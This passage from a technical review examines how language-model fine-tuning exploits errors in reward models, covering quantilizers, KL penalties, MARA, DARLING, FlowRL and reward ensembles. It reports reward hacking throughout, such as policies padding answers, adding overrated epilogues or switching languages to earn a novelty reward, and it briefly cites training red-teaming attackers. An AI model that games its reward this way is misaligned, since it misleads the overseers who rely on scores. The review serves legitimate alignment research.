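A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the reference model, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This limit applies to any kind of harm the score leaves out, even if the developer can't measure it. Among all strategies with the same cap on harm, a quantilizer has the highest expected score.

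In the four-answer example, A, B and C together make up exactly the top 10% of the reference model's answers. A 0.1-quantilizer gives C only 1% of the time and has a true quality of 0.99, slightly better than the usual target at any β. A 0.01-quantilizer gives C 10% of the time and has a quality of 0.92. At a q of 0.001, C fills the whole selected fraction, so the protection disappears and quality falls to 0.20. The KL penalty is less strict because it limits an average, and at a β of 0.02 it allows C's probability to rise 600-fold.

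Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap. An answer can win only if it is among the n samples, so its probability can rise by at most a factor of n.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows how much the guarantee depends on errors having one direction. Suppose the reward model overrates the reference model's answers by an average of at most k, and never underrates an answer by more than c. The quantilizer's true quality is then at least its average score minus

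( k + (1 − q) · c ) / q

With k at 0.001, q at 0.1 and no underrating, the loss is at most 0.01. If the reward model could underrate answers by up to 0.1, the possible loss would rise to 0.91, because the selected 10% of answers could be overrated by 0.91 while the other 90% were underrated by 0.1, and the average error would still be 0.001. If underrating has no limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and imitating the base distribution gives the best guarantee.

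Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers achieved more true reward than proxy-maximising agents in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with a q of 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey points out that the trained quantilizers only approximate the ideal ones and learn from a limited number of demonstrations.

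MIRI adds that a quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The cap on how much a quantilizer can raise an answer's probability has to apply to the whole answer, because caps on successive choices multiply. If a program applied a 0.5-quantilizer separately to each of 20 tokens, the probability of a particular sequence could rise by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

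### Errors that variety does not average out

Covering several kinds of answer gives little protection if the reward model overrates them all for the same reason. Suppose a ghost story, a rescue story and a ship's log each deserve a 5, and a sentimental epilogue lowers each one's quality to 4 but raises its score from the reward model to 6. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over the top-scoring stories will write all three kinds equally often, always with an epilogue. A count of plots would show plenty of variety, but the average quality would be 4, the same as if the policy wrote only ghost stories with epilogues.

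Length and agreement with the user can affect scores in the same way across many kinds of answer. The correlation between the modes' errors is then close to 1, so adding modes to an even mixture barely reduces the variance of its error. In molecule design, there is some reason to expect candidates from different modes to fail separately, because they may bind to a protein in different ways, but stories with different plots can still share a style that the reward model overrates.

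Random errors can also cause trouble for a GFlowNet, especially when some rewards are very small. Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, proves a bound on how far noise moves the trained policy's distribution. The noise must be small and independent for each finished object, with a mean of 0 and the same variance σ² throughout. The expected KL divergence between the distributions trained on noisy and true rewards is then at most

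(σ²/2) · ( 1/R_min² + N/Z² )

Here R_min is the smallest reward, N is the number of possible objects, and Z is the sum of their rewards. For the four lighthouse stories, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.0013. If the lowest reward were 0.1 instead of 1, the bound would be about 0.125, a hundred times higher. A related theorem limits how much the noise can raise the training loss, and that limit grows with 1/R_min⁴.

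Yu suggests adding a small constant to every reward to reduce this sensitivity. But like inverse probability scaling, the constant also evens out the probabilities, so bad answers become more common.

The theorem doesn't cover a bias shared by many answers, because it assumes independent errors that average 0. It also doesn't fit the usual way of turning scores into GFlowNet rewards. If R contains exp(r/β), an error e in the score r multiplies R by exp(e/β), so the noise is larger for answers with higher rewards and can be very large when β is small.

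### Staying close and spreading out

A more varied policy is not necessarily closer to the reference model. In the four-answer example, a policy that always gives the ordinary answer D has no variety, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.11. A policy that gives A, B and C equally often is more varied but has a divergence of 3.2. This policy makes C 333 times as common as in the reference model, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer makes it only 10 times as common.

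The KL bound depends on a policy only through its average score and its distance from the reference model, so two policies that match on both get the same guarantee, however they spread their probability. Making a rare answer as likely as common ones increases that distance, and an answer may be rare under the reference model because people seldom write that way. An objective that spreads probability evenly over high-scoring answers can therefore remove some of the protection that comes from keeping such answers rare.

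The word "hedging" can refer to either strategy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to mean balancing the proxy reward against closeness to the reference model when choosing among sampled answers. Its methods aim for the "hacking threshold", the strength of optimisation beyond which the output moves further from the reference model without any gain in true reward. In its analysis, true reward can keep rising with optimisation, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. If it keeps falling, the safest choice is the reference model itself.

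Spreading out can still be much better than concentrating on the wrong answer. The even mixture of A, B and C has a true quality of 0.73, compared with 0.20 for a policy that always gives C. That advantage depends on most of the high-scoring answers being good. If nine of ten high-scoring clusters were as bad as C and the tenth were as good as A, an even mixture would have a quality of only 0.28.

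## Objectives that keep several high-scoring answers

Several training methods aim for something like the even mixture of A, B and C while still using a single reward. (*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a distribution over reward functions.) The designers of these methods mostly wanted variety for its own sake, so most of their experiments measured how varied the answers became and whether their quality dropped. Few tested whether the reward model's mistakes did less harm.

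### A flat reward above a threshold

GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It follows from the formula for the odds between two answers in the target distribution. Those odds are even when the rarer answer's reward is higher by β times the difference between the two log-probabilities under the reference model. MARA sets the rewards of good answers so that this always holds. The developer chooses a threshold τ for what counts as good, and the program picks one good answer z as an anchor. The new reward is

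r̄(y) = r(y), if r(y) < τ

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)), if r(y) ≥ τ

For every answer above the threshold, π₀(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) then equals π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β), which doesn't depend on y. The target gives all of these answers the same probability and leaves the others in their usual proportions to one another. A training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them.
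2. Among the answers that score at least τ, the program picks the one that the reference model finds most probable as the anchor.
3. It replaces the reward of every answer that scores at least τ, using the formula above, and keeps the other rewards as they are.
4. An ordinary algorithm such as RLOO updates the policy with the new rewards.

A developer who doesn't know the range of the scores can set τ to an upper percentile of the scores in the batch. MARA doesn't require a measure of how much two answers differ.

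The change has two opposite effects on reward errors. Above the threshold the size of the score no longer matters, so a wildly overrated answer gains no more than one that barely passes. But the added term also cancels the KL penalty's charge for rare answers. After the penalty, an answer above the threshold earns

r(z) + β · log π₀(z) − β · log π(y)

The reference model's probability for y no longer appears, and the last term is an entropy bonus. The objective therefore no longer protects the policy by keeping it close to the reference model on exactly the answers that the reward model scores highest.

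In the four-answer example, with β at 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.0. C's reward falls from 1.1 to 1.039, just high enough to offset A being 50 times as probable under the reference model. A, B and C each get a third of the target probability. The table compares the target's true quality with that of ordinary training.

| β | Ordinary target | MARA target |
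|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

MARA makes the outcome much less sensitive to β, which helps a developer who can't tell which β gives the highest true quality. At a β of 0.1, though, it does harm by raising the share of C from 2.5% to 32%.

As with any even mixture, the result depends on what share of the answers above the threshold are good. If nine flawed answers like C passed it along with A and B, true quality would be 0.35, below the untrained model's 0.55. The target also gives equal probability to each text rather than each kind of story, so a flawed story gets more total probability if many versions of it pass the threshold. Longer texts get a larger bonus, because each extra token lowers a text's log-probability. At a β of 0.001, a story whose log-probability is 500 lower than the anchor's gets a bonus of half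 a point.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested MARA in their experiment with Qwen3-1.7B and chat prompts, in which GRPO and RLOO left the number of distinct answers almost unchanged. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the reward model was a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model. A larger reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, then scored answers to a separate set of prompts. The table gives the figures from the October 2025 version of the paper, with standard errors in brackets for the last two columns.

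| Training | Training reward | Held-out reward | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.94 | 1.166 (0.076) | 4.01 (0.25) |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 (0.102) | 3.96 (0.25) |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 (0.100) | 3.88 (0.24) |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.451 (0.103) | 4.14 (0.23) |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.604 (0.113) | 4.62 (0.26) |

RLOO earned the most training reward but scored lower than both versions of MARA on the held-out model. One would expect this if a flatter reward reduced over-optimisation, but the evidence is weak. The reverse version beat RLOO by 0.17, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference. The forward version beat it by 0.32, about twice its standard error. These standard errors come from resampling the test results, so they don't include variation between training runs.

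The held-out model is also a poor measure of true quality. It comes from the same developer as the training model and may share its biases, and a model of this name did little better than guessing on creative writing in *Writing-Zero*. No people judged the answers. RLOO's held-out score was still higher than the starting model's, so these runs didn't reach the point where further optimisation leaves a policy worse than it started.

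The results for variety are mixed as well. Both versions of MARA produced more varied wording than GRPO and RLOO, and the forward version gave more distinct answers. But the average difference in meaning (0.186 for the reverse version, 0.193 for the forward) was no better than after GRPO or RLOO. The forward version did best, which is odd because the proof that MARA's target is flat covers only the reverse penalty.

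GX-Chen and colleagues also used MARA to design molecules. The reward combined a simulation of how well a molecule binds to a protein with estimates of whether it resembles a drug and whether chemists could make it. Over five runs, MARA found an average of 6,834 molecules that scored above 0.8, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. It didn't find more structurally distinct groups of molecules (59 compared with 67, with wide margins of error). The experiment used the same simulated score to train the policy and evaluate the results, so it couldn't have exposed an error in that score.

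The abstract of the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) claims that MARA produces high-quality solutions while covering high-reward modes broadly. It does not claim that MARA protects against a faulty reward.

### Quality multiplied by difference

Another approach is to pay the policy for being different. In DARLING, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, a classifier trained on human annotations decides whether two answers to a prompt mean much the same thing. If dᵢ is the share of the other answers in the group that differ from answer i, the reward is

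r̄ᵢ = rᵢ · dᵢ

Suppose a group has three rescue stories that each score 8 for quality and a ship's log that scores 6. DARLING lowers each rescue story's reward to 2.67 because the story differs from only one of the other three responses. The log differs from all three, so its reward stays at 6. DARLING therefore makes the log more common, whereas training on quality alone would make it less common.

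Multiplying a Bradley-Terry quality score by a measure of difference is risky because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Suppose one answer has a quality score of 8 and a difference of 1/3 from the other answers, and a second has a quality score of 6 and a difference of 1. If the reward model added 100 to every quality score, the rewards would be 36 and 106, and would depend almost entirely on difference. If it subtracted 10, they would be −0.67 and −4, and the policy would learn to repeat itself. Li and colleagues chose multiplication because it avoids tuning weights for quality and difference. Adding the two after rescaling them worked about as well in their tests.

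DARLING could limit how far a single exploit spreads. Suppose the classifier can distinguish the four answers in the example. If C makes up a share p of the policy's answers, each copy of C receives an average reward of 1.1 · (1 − p), which falls as C becomes more common. Without a KL penalty, training would settle where A, B and C receive the same reward, with C at 37.5% of answers and A and B at 31.25% each. True quality would be 0.70, close to the figure for MARA. But if several plots ended with the same overrated epilogue, the classifier would probably count the stories as different, and the epilogue would keep its full reward.

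Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with Athene-RM-8B as the reward model. They used GPT-4o as the judge for win rates on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge for EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test scored by Elo rating.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard writing | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
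| 8B, starting model | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, starting model | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Two other methods kept some of the variety in the smaller model's answers but scored lower than GRPO on AlpacaEval. One, DivPO, trains the model toward the most unusual of the high-quality answers, and the other raises the reward for answers that the policy was unlikely to give.

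The judges here had nothing to do with the reward model, which makes this a better check on quality than the one for MARA. At first sight, then, rewarding difference also led to better answers. But DARLING makes another change to GRPO. Like Dr. GRPO, it stops dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the 8B model:

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard writing | Distinct answers |
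|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Difference reward with the division | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| DARLING (difference reward, no division) | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Dropping the division alone produced nearly all of the gain on creative writing and more than half of the gain on AlpacaEval, with hardly any increase in variety. Because the change works by magnifying reward errors less, this result is evidence about those errors, but it has little to do with keeping several answers. The difference reward accounts for most of the variety, and on creative writing it had almost no further effect on quality once the division was gone.

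A reward for difference is also a proxy that a policy can exploit. Li and colleagues tried replacing DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the policy often earned this reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING with the classifier.

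*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) guards against such tricks with a quality gate. An answer earns credit for being different only if the reward model's score for it passes a threshold set for that prompt. Separate penalties apply to excessive length, the wrong language and broken formatting. C would still pass the gate, because it has the highest score of all.

An example from Li and colleagues' paper shows that answers can vary and still share a fault. A user asks which shop to try first for a leather wallet and wants a single suggestion without reasons. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, but every answer also lists its reasons at length. A reward model that favours detail could cause this, though the paper doesn't show how a model trained with GRPO alone answers the same prompt.

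In image generation, *GARDO* (2025) treats reward hacking and loss of variety separately. To limit reward hacking, it uses adaptive regularisation and a reference model that it updates during training. *GARDO* reports that this didn't actively encourage variety, so it adds a bonus for high-quality images that differ from the others. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* proposes that the reward's biases cause the loss of variety, as when a model produces overexposed pictures in a single style because they score well. If so, correcting the reward should restore some variety, but there is no reason to expect a bonus for variety to remove the biases.

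### Matching a distribution instead of maximising a reward

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapt GFlowNet training to long chains of reasoning. They present it as a shift from maximising reward to matching the whole reward distribution. Leaving aside some adjustments for stability, the loss for each sampled answer is

loss = ( log Z + log π(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/β )²

A small network learns to estimate log Z for each prompt. The loss is zero for every answer only if π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which is the usual target distribution. Zhu and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is equivalent, in expected gradient, to minimising the reverse KL divergence from the target. So FlowRL has the same target and divergence as ordinary training with a KL penalty. The contrast with reward maximisation applies to training with little or no penalty.

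FlowRL multiplies the reward by 15, which corresponds to a β of about 0.067. With the raw scores of the four-answer example, that target would have a true quality of 0.96. But the loss made gradients explode on long answers, so FlowRL divides the log-probabilities by the length of the answer. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect on the target. If all answers have L tokens, the effective β becomes β/L. For answers of 100 tokens it would be 0.00067, and the target in the example would consist almost entirely of C. FlowRL also rescales rewards within each group, so the exact figures wouldn't carry over to real training, but dividing by length to stabilize training can still turn a moderate target into an extremely concentrated one.

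This matters much less when answers are either right or wrong, because even a tiny β leaves the correct answers in their original proportions, as Kruszewski and colleagues proved. FlowRL's experiments are all on mathematics and code. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 35.6% accuracy with FlowRL, 32.5% with GRPO and 32.0% with PPO. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4%, 38.3% and 43.3%, respectively. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions as nearly twice as diverse as those from PPO, the most diverse of the other methods.

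Liu and colleagues doubt that matching a distribution explains these gains. When they replaced the learned estimate of log Z with a random number at every step, average accuracy rose slightly, to 36.2%. They also tested FlowRL on an artificial target with three separate peaks. Its samples were spread almost evenly and missed the peaks, much like those from the random-number version.

GFlowRL estimates log Z from the group of answers that GRPO already samples. If the policy matched its target, r(y)/β + log π₀(y) − log π(y) would equal log Z for every answer, so GFlowRL averages this quantity over the group. It also clips extreme values. Average accuracy on the six benchmarks rose to 40.9%, and a language-model judge rated the diversity of solutions at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for FlowRL and 1.21 for GRPO.

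GFlowRL's only test with a noisier reward was in red-teaming, where a policy learns to write prompts that get other models to produce harmful content. FlowRL failed to converge on this task. GFlowRL trained stably, and its attacks succeeded 82.5% of the time on one benchmark and 79.5% on another, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for the best earlier method. This shows that training can remain stable with a noisy reward, but it is little evidence about a biased one, since classifiers also decided which attacks had succeeded. Neither FlowRL nor GFlowRL has results for stories or advice with a learned reward model.

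### Changing the penalty or the constraint

Li and colleagues' *The Choice of Divergence* introduces DPH-RL, a method that trains a model to keep producing the starting model's correct answers. A program can identify correct answers in database queries and mathematics, but for fiction someone would first have to select good stories. If the reward model selected them, it would include weak stories that it scores too highly.

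A forward KL penalty on its own can make reward errors worse. It charges the policy for abandoning answers that the reference model often gives, but almost nothing for making a rare answer common. Applying it to the four-answer example gives these values for the target's true quality:

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
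| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

At a β of 0.1, the policy gives the ordinary answer D a probability of 15% under the forward penalty, compared with about 6% under the reverse penalty. The forward penalty therefore preserves more of the reference model's behavior, but the policy still puts 75% on C, so it is wrong most of the time.

*SAGE* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in its review of methods for verifiable rewards. According to the review, removing the KL penalty, relaxing it or replacing it with a forward KL penalty can increase the range of problems a model solves when given many attempts. However, these changes often destabilise training, causing reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt.

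Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, turn the usual problem around. They look for the policy with the highest entropy among those whose average reward is at least as high as that of the ordinary target. The solution is

π(y) = exp(λ · r(y)) / Z

where λ is just large enough to meet the requirement. The reference model doesn't appear in it. A second version also limits the KL divergence from the reference model, and its solution has the same form as the target with an entropy bonus.

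The constraint measures quality by the reward model's score, so it doesn't distinguish overrated answers from good ones. In the four-answer example with β at 0.1, the ordinary target has an average score of 0.97 and a true quality of 0.95. The policy with the highest entropy at that average score gives C 33% of the time and D 12% of the time, and its true quality is only 0.68. A developer comparing the two would see that the second has the same score and more variety. With β at 0.01, the ordinary target's average score is almost 1.10, and a policy can reach that average only by giving C nearly every time, which leaves almost no variety.

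When the answers are real text, leaving out the reference model also removes the main safeguard against nonsense. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of leaving it out depends on the reference model's quality. When training on freshly sampled answers, they raise entropy only when an answer is correct, but a program can't check whether a story is correct.

Pan and colleagues tested both versions offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs, with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to rate answers to MT-Bench and separately measured variety in wording, meaning and sentence structure. They report more variety than with ordinary preference training in every setting, without a loss of quality. But in offline training the policy never sends new answers to a reward model, so it has much less opportunity to discover an answer like C. Sinha and colleagues also did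 not test inverse probability scaling with a faulty reward, since their benchmark had complete lists of valid answers.

### How close training gets to its target

All the calculations for the four-answer example assume that training reaches its target. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measures how well several methods reach their target when researchers can sample from it directly. Each task combines a prompt with a behaviour that a simple program can detect, such as using a Chinese character, swearing or mentioning goblins. The target is the original model's distribution, restricted to answers that show the behaviour. The usual target for a right-or-wrong reward converges to this distribution as β approaches zero.

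To get exact samples from these targets, they sampled 50 million answers of at most 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of 20 prompts. They chose 21 tasks in which the behaviour occurred in between about 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 answers. They then measured the compute used and the KL divergence, in both directions, between the target and each trained model's distribution over answers with the behaviour.

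No method was both efficient and accurate. The baseline was plain fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour, which the researchers collected by sampling the original model until it produced them. The more sophisticated training methods from earlier work, including GFlowNet training, were no more efficient. GFlowNet training reached a slightly lower reverse KL divergence at its largest budget, but the difference was smaller than the standard error. Training mostly failed on the rarest behaviours because the methods found so few examples to learn from.

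Even the better results did not closely match the target distribution. On one task about swearing, fine-tuning used 3.7 million model runs, and the reverse KL divergence was still 4.3, which means that a typical answer from the trained model was about 74 times as likely under that model as under the target. Two further tasks used answers of up to 2,048 tokens and a language model to detect the behaviour. Every method did worse on these tasks, partly because KL divergence adds up over the length of an answer.

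*PosteriorBench* doesn't test MARA, DARLING or FlowRL, and the methods it tests get only a yes-or-no label for each answer, whereas a graded score can guide a policy before it finds a good answer. But its targets are in one respect easier than MARA's, because they keep the original proportions among qualifying answers, while MARA's target requires the rarest qualifying answers to become as common as the most frequent. A policy trained with MARA on a few answers per prompt will probably fall well short of an even spread. It may miss rare good stories as well as rare flawed ones that an even spread would have made common.

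## Optimising against several reward functions

If a developer doubts a single reward model, they can train several and compare the scores. When the scores for a story differ widely, either some of the models have scored it wrongly or they have learned different preferences. Most methods treat such disagreement as a warning and lower the story's reward. A newer method, ROSA, trains the policy to score well on each reward function some of the time.

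### Pessimistic ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combined an ensemble's scores by taking their average, their minimum, or their average minus λ times their variance. Later work often subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance. For yes-or-no criteria, taking the minimum requires a unanimous verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the reference score for their rubric-trained policies this way.

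Suppose three reward models score the four answers from the earlier example. All three give the good stories A and B a 1.0, but they may differ on the flawed story C, whose true quality is 0.2.

| Scores for C | Average | Minimum | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 3.0, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.13 | 0.2 | −0.19 |
| 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 1.10 |

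C overtakes the good stories when its combined score exceeds 1.0. Averaging prevents this if one model makes a small mistake but not if it makes a large one. The pessimistic rules prevent it in both cases. If all three models make the same mistake, the combined score is wrong by the same amount.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator and much smaller proxies. Each ensemble had five copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators.

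The first experiment chose the best of up to 12,500 sampled answers. Neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single model. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a β of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

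### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so taking the minimum across models could just select the model whose scores are lowest overall. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

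The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but those with different pretraining often disagreed about which answer was best. Ensembles of models with different pretraining also worked better than ensembles with shared pretraining or single models. On Reddit posts, when each method was used to pick the best of several summaries, the pick beat the starting policy's summary 90% of the time for ensembles with different pretraining, using their average score, 87.3% for those with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences scored these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

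Reinforcement learning still exploited the ensembles. In one set of conversations, about 8% of both the answers annotators preferred and those they rejected were formatted as lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length on the Reddit task. On another task, where the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

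Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble of reward models estimates its uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimates it far from the training data. Optimisation can move the policy to text where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way and give similar scores, so a penalty for disagreement does not discourage that text.

Judges from different companies also share many errors. This correlation limits what averaging can achieve, as it does with an even mixture of modes. If n equally error-prone judges have errors with correlation ρ, they are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent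 judges. An unlimited number with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

An "error" in this test meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 annotators. The annotators disagreed with each other on many items, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable minority readings.

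Judges can be accurate and still make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 91% to 93% of pairs from RewardBench. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A group of six frontier models and five smaller open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the first three models (91.5% against 93.3%).

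Some methods use uncertainty to decide how much to learn from an answer, without lowering its score. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics with pairs of judges. Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a policy that scored 0.307 on HealthBench, between the scores from training with each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). They then set the reward to the group average for any answer on which the judges strongly disagreed, so that its advantage was zero. This affected only about 5% of answers but raised the score to 0.347. Their best configuration reached 0.364. The gain is hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini graded the test and was also a judge in one of the training pairs.

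Running many judges takes a lot of compute, so Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a single reward model to predict a range of possible rewards. GRPO then gives less weight to answers with a wide range, which limits how far one inflated score can distort the advantages of its group. But the ranges are guaranteed to be accurate only if new answers resemble the ones used to calibrate them, and the model's answers gradually move away from those during reinforcement learning.

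### Covering each judge's favourite

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy should respond to uncertainty about the reward by varying its answers. Their method is called ROSA, short for Randomized Objectives, Set Actions. It starts from a probability distribution ρ over reward functions R. The policy writes n answers, each reward function scores all of them, and only the highest score from each function counts:

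J(π) = E[ max( R(y₁), …, R(yₙ) ) ]

The average is over both the sampled answers and the reward functions. If α_k is the probability of reward function R_k, the estimated gradient is the sum of Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ) over the n answers, with

Aᵢ = Σₖ α_k · ( maxⱼ R_k(yⱼ) − max_{j≠i} R_k(yⱼ) )

The second maximum leaves out answer i, so the difference is how much the group's highest score under that reward function would fall without it. An answer gets credit from a reward function only if it alone has the highest score in the group, and the credit is its margin over the second-highest score.

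Suppose two equally weighted judges score four lighthouse stories:

| Story | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average | Minimum | ROSA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost story | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Rescue story | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ghost story with a rescue | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Dull story | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average and the minimum both favour the compromise. ROSA reinforces the two stories that one judge loves and the other dislikes.

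ROSA needs both the maximum over the n answers and the disagreement between reward functions to make its best policy varied. With one reward function, a policy that always writes the highest-scoring story already gets the highest possible maximum, so variety can't raise it. With several reward functions but an average over the n answers, the objective reduces to ordinary training on the average reward, which again has a best policy that always gives the same answer.

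A simple case shows how much variety ROSA produces. Each judge gives 1 to a different favourite and 0 to everything else. If the policy writes judge i's favourite with probability pᵢ, at least one of n answers pleases that judge with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. For two judges with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the objective is

J = 0.75 · (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) + 0.25 · (1 − pⁿ)

where p is the probability of the first judge's favourite. Setting the derivative to zero gives

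p / (1 − p) = (0.75 / 0.25)^(1/(n − 1))

With two samples, the exponent is 1 and the policy splits its answers 0.75 to 0.25, matching the weights. With four samples, the odds fall to the cube root of 3, about 1.44, and the split is about 0.59 to 0.41. A larger group has a good chance of including the more popular answer anyway, so the policy can write the other one more often.

If the judges have equal weights, the best policy splits evenly between their favourites whenever n is at least 2. If the weights are unequal, the best policy may leave out a judge's favourite. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best policy never writes the third judge's favourite when n is 2, but writes it about 11% of the time when n is 4.

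GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each rewarding correct answers in a different range of lengths. Ordinary training on the average reward produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems overall. Unlike a bonus for difference, ROSA doesn't need a measure of how much two answers differ, but someone has to supply the reward functions.

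### Training with mistaken judges

The same researchers tested whether ROSA helps when some reward functions are wrong. They trained Gemma 2B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight simulated judges for each problem. Each judge had a target answer and gave a reward of 1 to any response that matched it. Six, three or one of the eight targets were correct, and the training program had no information about which. ROSA was more robust to the wrong targets than ordinary training on the average reward, training on the minimum, and training on the average minus the standard deviation. A ROSA-trained model also solved more problems from AIME 2025, another mathematics competition, when it had several attempts at each.

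The pessimistic baselines were bound to perform poorly in this test. In every setting, some judges were right and others wrong, so no answer could match all eight targets. The minimum reward was therefore always 0, which provided no training signal.

Subtracting the standard deviation can be worse. If a share f of the judges accept an answer, its reward is f − √(f(1 − f)), which is negative whenever f is between 0 and one half. With three correct judges, the right answer gets −0.11, while an answer that no judge accepts gets 0. Coste and colleagues instead subtract λ times the variance, which would have given the right answer 0.26 with a λ of 0.5. The result is therefore weak evidence against pessimism in general.

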